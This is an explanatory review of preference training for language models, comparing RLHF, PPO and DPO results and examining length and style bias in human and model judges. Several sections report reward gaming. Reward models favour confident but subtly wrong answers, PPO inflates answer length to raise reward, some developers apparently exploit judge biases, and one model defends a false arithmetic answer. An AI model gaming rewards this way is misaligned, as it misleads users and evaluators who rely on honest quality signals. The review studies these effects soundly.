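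| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (answers both true and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

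SFT caused some of these losses. On translation, the SFT model lost about five points, and PPO models then lost more. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so most of that loss came from SFT.

To reduce the losses, the researchers paired each PPO step with training to predict text from GPT-3's original pretraining data. This brought SQuAD scores back to GPT-3's level, raised HellaSwag scores above it, and recovered most of the loss on DROP and translation, with little effect on labellers' preferences. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the final model still scored 59.9 on SQuAD, compared with GPT-3's 64.3, and only 15.2 on DROP.

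Even at 100 times its usual strength, the KL penalty didn't restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. The researchers tested this seemingly easier solution on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3 as the starting point. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty only measures how the model's answers to the training prompts have changed, and customers seldom asked for anything like SQuAD.

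Preference training clearly helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The SFT model gave true answers 51.5% of the time, but only 27.1% of its answers were both true and informative, because it often avoided falsehood by saying little. The PPO model's answers were true 75.5% of the time and almost always informative as well. Separate models trained to score the answers produced these percentages, so the exact values are less certain than the large gap between them. The benefit also depended on model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretraining text gave true answers slightly less often than GPT-3 of the same size.

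### Dialogue without a demonstration stage

Anthropic trained a conversational assistant at about the same time, without any demonstrations from labellers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began with a context-distilled 52-billion-parameter model. Context distillation trains a model to answer as if its input always included a particular prompt, in this case a set of example conversations with a good assistant. The researchers describe this method as much closer to prompting than to SFT, so their baseline corresponds roughly to the prompted GPT-3 in OpenAI's experiment.

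Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at every turn. For one dataset, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The first round used only the context-distilled model and produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The second round mostly used best-of-16 replies and added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons. In a final round of about five weeks, the team retrained the models roughly every week and collected another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on their replies.

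Crowdworkers preferred the preference-trained models to the context-distilled one, and the weekly retraining brought a further significant improvement. Crowdworkers may have become better at the task over those weeks, which would confound the comparison, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with the same amount of data for each method. The results are Elo scores, as in chess, which are Bradley–Terry rewards rescaled so that a reward gap of 1 equals 174 points.

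The sampling settings may have exaggerated the gain. Many systems use top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. Bai and colleagues turned it off for every model, including the baseline, because their preference-trained models did better without it. The baseline probably needed top-p sampling more, for the same reason that high temperatures tend to hurt SFT models more. However, the group's earlier work used top-p sampling and found larger Elo gaps, though the crowdworkers also changed between the two studies.

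The labels were noisier than OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and did not try to filter workers by agreement. The reward model still chose the better reply 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of how a US presidential election works to a reply that admitted not knowing. Crowdworkers had similar weaknesses, often choosing replies with web links that did not work, although they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful.

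Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A reward model trained on data for only one did much worse than chance on the other, because refusing a dangerous request looks unhelpful. Training on both kinds of data worked better, particularly for large models. The resulting assistant was helpful and much less harmful, whereas the assistant trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

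The effect of preference training on benchmark scores depended on model size. Small models became much worse across a wide range of tasks. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions without worked examples and did about as well as before on questions with them. TriviaQA, a quiz that tests factual recall, was the only task on which the larger models did not beat their base models. Preference training also improved the programming scores of models already tuned on code.

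This is a better result than OpenAI's, and Anthropic got it without mixing in pretraining text. The choice of tasks explains some of the difference, since Anthropic's average left out translation and the reading-comprehension tests on which InstructGPT lost most. It doesn't explain all of it, because the results also differed on HellaSwag, which both studies included. The larger Anthropic models improved on it, while OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model fell from 78.1% to 74.3% after PPO alone. The two projects also differed in their demonstrations, prompts and reward models, and neither isolated the cause.

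The other prominent dialogue project of 2022 was DeepMind's Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how Sparrow could write a Google search query, read a fragment of the page it found, and then reply. Its baseline was again a prompted model, dialogue-prompted Chinchilla (DPC). A comparison with DPC isolates the effect of training only if both models get the same search results, because a fact from the web can improve an answer however the model was trained.

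### Preference tuning in open models

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on hired labellers, which few other groups could afford at that scale. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) is a framework that simulates labellers with language models, so that researchers can develop and compare feedback-based methods without hiring people. Open projects have since made language models their main source of preference labels.

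*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of assistants from 2024. The developers began with 271,000 prompts and an SFT model with 8 billion parameters. Several models, some with around 70 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The developers then used DPO to train the SFT model on these pairs. The GPT-4o scoring alone cost about $10,000.

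Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks using much weaker preference data. They kept the same SFT model and prompts, but took every chosen response from a model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected response from one with 1.5 billion. They assumed the larger model's response was better, which is true on average but not every time, and used no judge to score the responses. Imitation can hardly explain the gain, because the chosen responses came from a model no stronger than the one being trained. The gain seems to come from the difference between the two responses.

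They tested this more directly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. They had it answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it further either by SFT on its own answers or by DPO with its own answers as the chosen responses and a smaller Llama model's answers as the rejected ones.

| Benchmark | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
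| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.0 | 42.2 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate with a judge model) | 24.9 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 78.2 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 72.7 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.1 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.6 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Average | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

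DPO raised seven of the eight scores, most clearly for following precise instructions, and lowered the one for reasoning. The changes are small, and a gain of half a point on one benchmark means little. But swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the average to 63.2, so the improvement was not just a side effect of more training. SFT could not do well in this experiment, since a model has little to learn from copying its own responses, but the result shows that preference pairs can contain information that the chosen responses alone do not.

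Preference optimization is often no longer the last stage. Zhao and colleagues describe how recent systems combine SFT and preference optimization with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The training algorithm may again be PPO, but the reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on a preference between answers. A finished model's math score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of preference training unless the developers also publish the score from before this reinforcement learning stage.

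### A small model that gained almost nothing

Feng and Yang (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* that DPO added very little to SFT. They tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on two tasks. The first was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, with 283,011 training examples and 40,430 development examples.

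| Training | Best accuracy on the development set |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best combination beat SFT by 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs. The researchers ran each version once and rightly don't call the differences significant. DPO helped slightly more, by 0.78 points, when they used LoRA, which uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Switching from LoRA to training all the weights made a bigger difference than adding DPO did.

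This task could hardly have shown a large benefit. The chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was the wrong one, so the pairs contained exactly the same information as the demonstrations. The two losses are also nearly the same. Write z for the logarithm of the model's odds on the correct label. With only two labels,

SFT loss = −log σ(z)

DPO loss = −log σ(0.2 · z)

The second formula follows from the loss printed in the paper, which has no reference model, with β set to the chosen value of 0.2. Both losses fall as z rises. The main difference is that DPO keeps pushing harder on examples the model already gets right with confidence. On this task, DPO is practically another form of SFT, so it is no surprise that it did almost as well as SFT without any SFT beforehand.

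The second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines, with 131 poems for training. In each preference pair, the chosen response was Shakespeare's own text and the model generated the rejected one. The continuations were scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a continuation shares with the original. The best of three ways to build the pairs raised the score by 0.28 points, no more than the typical variation between repeated samples from a single model. SFT already trains the model to reproduce Shakespeare's words, and readers could much prefer a continuation that shares few of them.

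Feng and Yang recommend putting resources into SFT first, but only for models of GPT-2's class and amounts of data like theirs. That is sensible advice for a classifier with plenty of correct labels, but it doesn't show that small models can't learn from preferences. Preference training greatly changed the behaviour of Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 summarizer, which was only about six times larger than theirs. Anthropic's experiments are stronger evidence that size matters, because the same preference training improved the large models' benchmark results and worsened the small models' results.

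## What does it show when a model's answers are preferred to human-written ones?

When judges prefer a model's answers to human ones, the significance of the result depends largely on who wrote the human answers and how hard they tried. Judges preferred the Reddit summarizer's output in 61% of comparisons, but the human summaries were a line or two that people had added to their own posts. When other models' answers were compared with those of paid writers, the margins were much smaller.

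### Paid demonstrators and hired writers

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer with references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors, most with university degrees, used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, which took an average of 15 minutes each. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used roughly 16,000 of these comparisons to train the reward model.

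Judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. This 175-billion-parameter model used SFT followed by best-of-64, with no reinforcement learning. In separate tests, best-of-64 beat the SFT model 68% of the time and PPO did so 58% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-64 brought little benefit. Best-of-64 probably did better than PPO partly because the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts and choose among the answers afterwards.

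On the Bradley–Terry scale, these figures imply that the SFT model alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time, and the PPO model about 45%. If that estimate is roughly right, the model needed its 64 attempts to come out ahead of demonstrators who had only one.

The same model beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this comparison, the researchers removed the model's references and hired new contractors, who worked from short instructions. Nakano and colleagues trusted the 56% result more. Judges can hardly check facts without references, and the Reddit answers differed enough in style for judges to tell them from the model's. Some contained links that judges were told not to open. Many ELI5 questions had also attracted only a few low-effort answers.

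Even the 56% preference rate doesn't show that the model is better than humans overall. The judges decided whether trustworthy references supported a claim, not whether it was true, and the researchers warn that this encourages a model to choose whichever references will convince the judges. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, the model did better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

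Bai and colleagues ran a similar test for dialogue. They hired well-reviewed freelance writers with a record of successful work, showed them some examples, and asked them to write both sides of nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the final assistant reply from each conversation and had their models generate 17 replacements. They used the one that their reward model ranked in the middle, so the models gained nothing from repeated attempts. Crowdworkers preferred replies from the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness over the writers' replies 56% of the time, and replies from the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time.

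The crowdworkers came from the same pool that had supplied the preference data. The writers had also chosen the questions, and the researchers considered many of them "softball questions" that were too easy and not very realistic. In one conversation, the model was asked for the origin of the word "gaol", and its reply contained mistakes that most readers would need a reference work to notice. When the researchers themselves asked the model whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes and then defended the answer. The researchers expected their models to be much less useful in practice than a capable human assistant.

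The human replies had faults too. Asked to explain fracking, one writer began by admitting that they didn't know exactly how it works, then gave a statistic that the researchers found somewhat misleading. The model explained fracking more fully, and the researchers thought its reply might simply be better.

### Human summaries that lose to almost anything

Some human-written reference answers are so poor that beating them shows very little. In the news evaluation by Stiennon and colleagues, the first three sentences of an article, used as a summary, scored 6.23 on a 7-point scale, while the human-written highlights scored 5.54. The three-sentence summaries were about 50% longer than the highlights, but a regression that adjusted for the difference in length still put their score at 5.68.

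The researchers suspected an error, so they checked a sample of the judgements. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights; the reverse happened in seven. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in the article, which would look made up to a labeller. Leaving out these 20 cases would have raised the highlights' relative score by about half a point, closing most of the 0.69-point gap. The labellers had judged sensibly. The highlights were bad summaries because news sites had never meant them to stand alone.

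*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with other judges and more models. Three annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each summary. The researchers also used XSUM, a dataset that treats the bold opening of a BBC article as its summary. In the table below, "faithful" is the share of ratings in which an annotator judged the summary true to its article, and relevance is scored from 1 to 5.

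| Summaries | Tuning | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, XSUM | Relevance, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | – | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |
| GPT-3, 175B, with five references in its prompt | None | 99% | 4.34 | 69% | 4.03 |
| Pegasus | SFT on the references | 97% | 4.38 | 57% | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, without examples | Instruction tuning | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |

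A base model with no tuning beat the human summaries on both datasets, and so did Pegasus, a summarizer trained to imitate them. A model therefore doesn't need preference optimization to beat human text of this kind.

A model trained to imitate people can produce answers that are preferred to theirs, because human mistakes are often hard to predict. If a hundred editors each add a different stray fact, no single stray fact is likely, and a model that mostly produces likely text will leave most of them out. Nakano and colleagues qualified their own result in a similar way. They did not expect imitation alone to win more than half the comparisons with demonstrators, but they allowed that it might if the model was less erratic than the people. Poor references still make a model's output worse. When Instruct Davinci had five XSUM references in its prompt, the share of its summaries that were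 faithful fell from 97% to 77%.

### Recognizing a better answer than one can write

In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of openly released models, Meta's researchers explain wins over human writers differently. Many of them initially favoured demonstrations, which provide a denser training signal, but changed their minds after collecting 27,540 demonstrations and more than a million comparisons.

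The researchers argue that even skilled annotators vary a great deal in how well they write, and that SFT copies their worst answers too. They say people are more consistent when they compare answers, so the reward model soon learns to give the worst ones low scores, and training removes them. They also argue that the ability of the best annotators caps what SFT can achieve, whereas preference training has no such cap, because people can recognize a better answer than they could write.

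Removing the worst answers is enough to produce a win rate like those above. In the three-answer example from the start, the demonstrators wrote the excellent answer 20% of the time, the adequate one 70% and the wrong one 10%. Suppose training only removes the wrong answer and leaves the other two in the same proportion. A judge who always picks the better answer, and splits evenly on equal ones, would then prefer the model to the demonstrators 55% of the time, even though it never writes anything better than their best answer. A win rate of 56% therefore does not show that a model writes better answers than its best demonstrators.

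The evidence in *Llama 2* that preference training can take a model beyond the best human writers is weaker. The researchers plotted the scores of answers from successive versions of the model, and the low scores gradually disappeared. But training against a reward model is meant to raise such scores, and would probably do so even if people noticed no improvement. The researchers also compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. This surprised them and persuaded them to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. But that model had only been through SFT, so preference training cannot explain the result.

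A less flattering explanation is that the human answers were careless and the judges shared the tastes of the people whose preferences had trained the model. The results fit the claim about careless answers quite well. WebGPT's win rate fell from 69% against Reddit users to 56% against paid demonstrators, although the judges and instructions also changed. The best-of-64 summarizer from Scheurer and colleagues had a win rate of only 50.8% against summaries that annotators had written carefully. Differences in length may explain part of the remaining margins.

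The models may also have won because they were trained to the judges' taste, and this is harder to rule out. The judges who compared WebGPT with its demonstrators followed the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, and the dialogue crowdworkers had trained the models they were judging. New judges also preferred WebGPT's answers, but they compared them only with the weaker Reddit answers. Still, a shared standard is not always unfair to the human writers. WebGPT's demonstrators had instructions that emphasized much the same criteria as the judges' instructions, and their answers still lost slightly more often than they won. The freelance dialogue writers had only examples and a general request, so they may have known less about what the crowdworkers wanted.

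People can probably recognize better answers than they can write, at least when the quality is apparent from the text. The mistakes about "gaol" show the limit of this ability. Bai and colleagues concluded from such cases that human feedback stops penalizing errors once they become subtle enough. A model can then keep winning comparisons without becoming more accurate.

### Judges who had no part in the training

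To get a fairer human standard, Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to write new summaries of 100 of the news articles. Annotators compared these with Instruct Davinci's summaries and rated the two about equal overall. The model copied more from the articles than the writers did and paraphrased less.

That tie is an average over annotators who disagreed. Individual annotators had stable preferences, some for the model and some for the writers, so the average depends as much on the mix of annotators as on the summaries. The details of the model's training are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues classify it as instruction-tuned, a label that covers both SFT and reinforcement learning, and warn that its training may have differed from what OpenAI had published. In any case, the model matched professional writers without having been trained on these annotators' preferences.

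In fiction and other literary prose, the outcome depended much more on the readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words that people and models wrote in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The human writers had trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The readers were 28 of these writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They chose between a human and a model excerpt without knowing which was which.

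GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all finished commercial assistants, first worked from prompts alone. The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

| Readers and question | Prompted assistants chosen over the expert writer | GPT-4o tuned on the author's books chosen over the expert writer |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
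| MFA-trained, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General, better writing | 57% | 70% |

The figures for the tuned model are the study's own estimates, and those for the prompted assistants are calculated from its odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds. The ratio of 1.87 for writing quality among MFA-trained readers therefore means a win rate of 58% for the model, not the 65% you would get by treating 1.87 as ordinary odds.

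Expert and general readers reached opposite verdicts on how well the prompted assistants wrote. A researcher who had recruited only from the public would have reported that the assistants wrote better than trained writers. The experts also agreed with one another far more about writing quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

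Supervised tuning on books, which used no readers' choices, changed the experts' verdict. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's assistant training, which includes preference optimization, so the tuned model was not a product of SFT alone. But the assistants had lost badly to the expert writers before the extra training on good prose, and that training made the difference. It also removed many signs of machine writing. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of those from the tuned models. Before tuning, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between how detectable a text was and how much the experts disliked it, but it explained almost none of that link afterwards.

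The losing writers were trained and working in their own field, so carelessness probably doesn't explain this win. The judges' preferences had also not shaped the model. But the result doesn't refute the idea in *Llama 2* that a model trained with SFT can't write better than its demonstrators. The model learned from books by prize-winning authors, and it beat MFA-trained writers imitating those authors, not the authors themselves. To test the idea, Chakrabarty and colleagues would have needed to compare the tuned models' writing with new pages by those authors.

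## How much of the measured gain is length and style?

Preference training tends to lengthen answers and judges tend to prefer long ones, so some of the measured gain may come from length. Length explains about a third of the gap in the most careful study with human judges, but nearly all of the reward gain in one later experiment with an open model.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Even within the narrow length limits of the Reddit data, the preference-trained models of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries than the references, because labellers preferred them. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts the labeller's choice from the identity of the two systems and the ratio of the two lengths:

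log-odds of A beating B = s(A) − s(B) + c · log( length of A / length of B )

Here s is the strength of a system and c is the value of extra length. After estimating both by regression, the researchers set the log ratio to zero, as if the two summaries were equally long, and recalculate the win rate.

For example, suppose a system wins 70% of comparisons with answers 1.3 times as long as its opponent's, and c is 1. A win rate of 70% means log-odds of log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Length contributes log 1.3, or 0.26. The remaining 0.59 corresponds to a win rate of 64%.

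The real correction was about as large, taking roughly 5 points off the preference-trained models' win rates against the reference summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained model and the SFT model. The preference-trained model also did better than the SFT model at every summary length the researchers examined.

This correction can remove too much. In the beach-trip example, the preference-trained model's summary was longer because it included more of the facts. The regression treats any benefit from those extra words as an effect of length, although a reader may have wanted the facts. The correction can also remove too little, because it assumes that extra length has the same effect for every system, which was not true on news articles. That third of the gap is therefore associated with length, but some of it may be real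 improvement.

### Training a model to be long

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much larger role for length in open models. They started from publicly available SFT versions of Meta's Llama with 7 billion parameters and used PPO to train them on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 of the human-labelled answer pairs from the project of that name.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of mostly technical question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
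- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with a prompt that asked for a good reply or a bad one, so nobody had to compare them.

PPO increased the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they compared the average reward before and after PPO, then averaged these differences over all the buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. If answers of 100 tokens always score 0 and answers of 200 tokens always score 1, a model that switches from the short answers to the long ones gains a full point of reward overall but nothing within any bucket.

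| Dataset | Total reward gain from PPO | Gain among answers of similar length | Share unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. The researchers trained another version with three times the KL penalty, which kept its answers to about 120 tokens. The share unrelated to length rose to 15%, but the total gain was only 0.20. The share on Stack may be high because the SFT model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, which left little room for PPO to increase the reward by lengthening them.

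These figures describe the reward model's scores, and judges might still see improvements that the scores miss. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about preferences:

length reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. One model trained on this reward with the usual KL penalty, and another trained without it. A third method used no further training. It drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared 500 answers per dataset.

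| Method | WebGPT: win rate against SFT (average tokens) | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training for length alone did about as well as training on the learned rewards, but it must have improved something besides length, because length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained for length won 56% with answers of 118 tokens.

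Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Padding an answer with repetition would move the model far from its starting point, so the penalty may push it to write more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer and won less often, which supports this explanation. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 may also have contributed by hurting the SFT model more.

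Two WebGPT examples show why length is hard to classify as good or bad. One question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO with the learned reward, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long, partly muddled explanation. The other question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. The PPO model made the same point, then went on to discuss safety, comfort and medical conditions. PPO made both answers longer, but it improved the first and mostly just added length to the second.

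The experiment shows that a 58% win rate over SFT is weak evidence that a model has learned what people prefer, since a reward with no information about preferences produced nearly the same result. It is less clear whether this also holds for the larger OpenAI and Anthropic models. The reward model for WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of human choices correctly, so PPO may have had little to learn from it except length. The simulated judges may also like long answers more than people do, as the researchers acknowledge.

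Much of the added length wasn't needed to score well with these judges. Rescaling the WebGPT rewards to keep them steadier during training cut the model's average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and it still won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

### Judge models and long answers

In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured PPO over SFT more than people did. The SFT model's win rate against PPO was 43% when people judged and 27% or 32% when GPT-4 did. On the Bradley–Terry scale, PPO's lead was 0.28 with people and 0.99 or 0.75 with GPT-4, which is around three times as large.

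The simpler instructions asked GPT-4 which summary did a better job of covering the most important points. The researchers found that, with these instructions, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The other version added that a good summary should be precise and concise and leave out irrelevant details. This brought GPT-4's results closer to the human ones, but they still differed.

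Some of the remaining difference could be noise in the human ratings. The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, and each pair that included an SFT summary got only one rating. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%. If GPT-4 with the simpler instructions had been right every time, and the raters had made random mistakes on the 23% of pairs where they disagreed with it, the human figure would have been about 38%. With 122 judgements, that is close enough to the actual 43% for chance to explain the rest.

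The comparison between DPO and PPO is harder to explain this way. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time with the simpler instructions and 54% with the other version. Random mistakes can move a win rate toward 50%, but not past it. A researcher who had used only the simpler instructions would have concluded that PPO was slightly better.

Judge models sometimes favour the shorter answer, and can be wrong when they do. In one of the dialogue examples, a user asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answers nine and then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The reply in the dataset is "11". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it direct and accurate.

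### AlpacaEval with length held equal

AlpacaEval is a widely used benchmark in which a judge model compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. In 2024 both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer could easily raise a score by asking for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when the model was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above that of a version of GPT-4 it had previously tied with.

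The researchers' correction extends the one for Reddit summaries. They fit a regression of this form:

log-odds of the system winning = difference in strength + φ · tanh( difference in length / its standard deviation ) + difficulty of the instruction

The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in the length difference has a smaller effect. The difficulty term accounts for the baseline being better at some instructions than others. Each system has its own φ, whereas the regression for Reddit summaries used one length coefficient for all. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which for GPT-4 Turbo was 41.9% when it was told to be concise and 51.6% when it was told to be detailed.

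The correction changed the leaderboard considerably:

| System | Average length relative to the baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 23.6% | 38.1% | up 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 1.23 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

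The last two are small open models trained on preferences. In the raw ranking they beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which is hard to believe, but they lost to both when length was held equal. Dubois and colleagues report that the largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, and think their developers may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. After the correction, these two models still had win rates near 30%, so length was far from the only reason for their wins.

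The regression has to extrapolate when it estimates how a system would do at lengths the system seldom writes. To show this, the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set of answers won 3.7% of the time, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and produced a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A mild restriction on φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual rate. Few developers would do this deliberately, but a corrected score is less reliable when a system's answers are much longer or shorter than the baseline's.

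As a check, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 systems with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge model favored long answers more than the voters did. The corrected scores may still have some length bias, because the voters may like long answers too.

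Judge models may also favor their own answers, but this seems to matter less. Claude 3 Opus's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 40.4% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 43.3% when Claude 3 Opus was, so both judges favored GPT-4 Turbo.

A more basic worry is that a judge model's preferences may not reflect anything that matters outside the comparison. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between judge models' preferences and results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests of alignment. If that is right, correcting for length makes judge models fairer but does not make them good measures of whether a tuned model is better.

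### What public voters reward

LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, later applied a similar correction to human votes. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the site's rankings: the length of an answer and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists in it. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

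In the LMSYS regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. An answer with the same advantage in lists would win only 51% of the time. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

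The table shows how some systems' overall ranks changed. Systems can tie for the same rank.

| System | No correction | Correcting for length | Correcting for formatting | Correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

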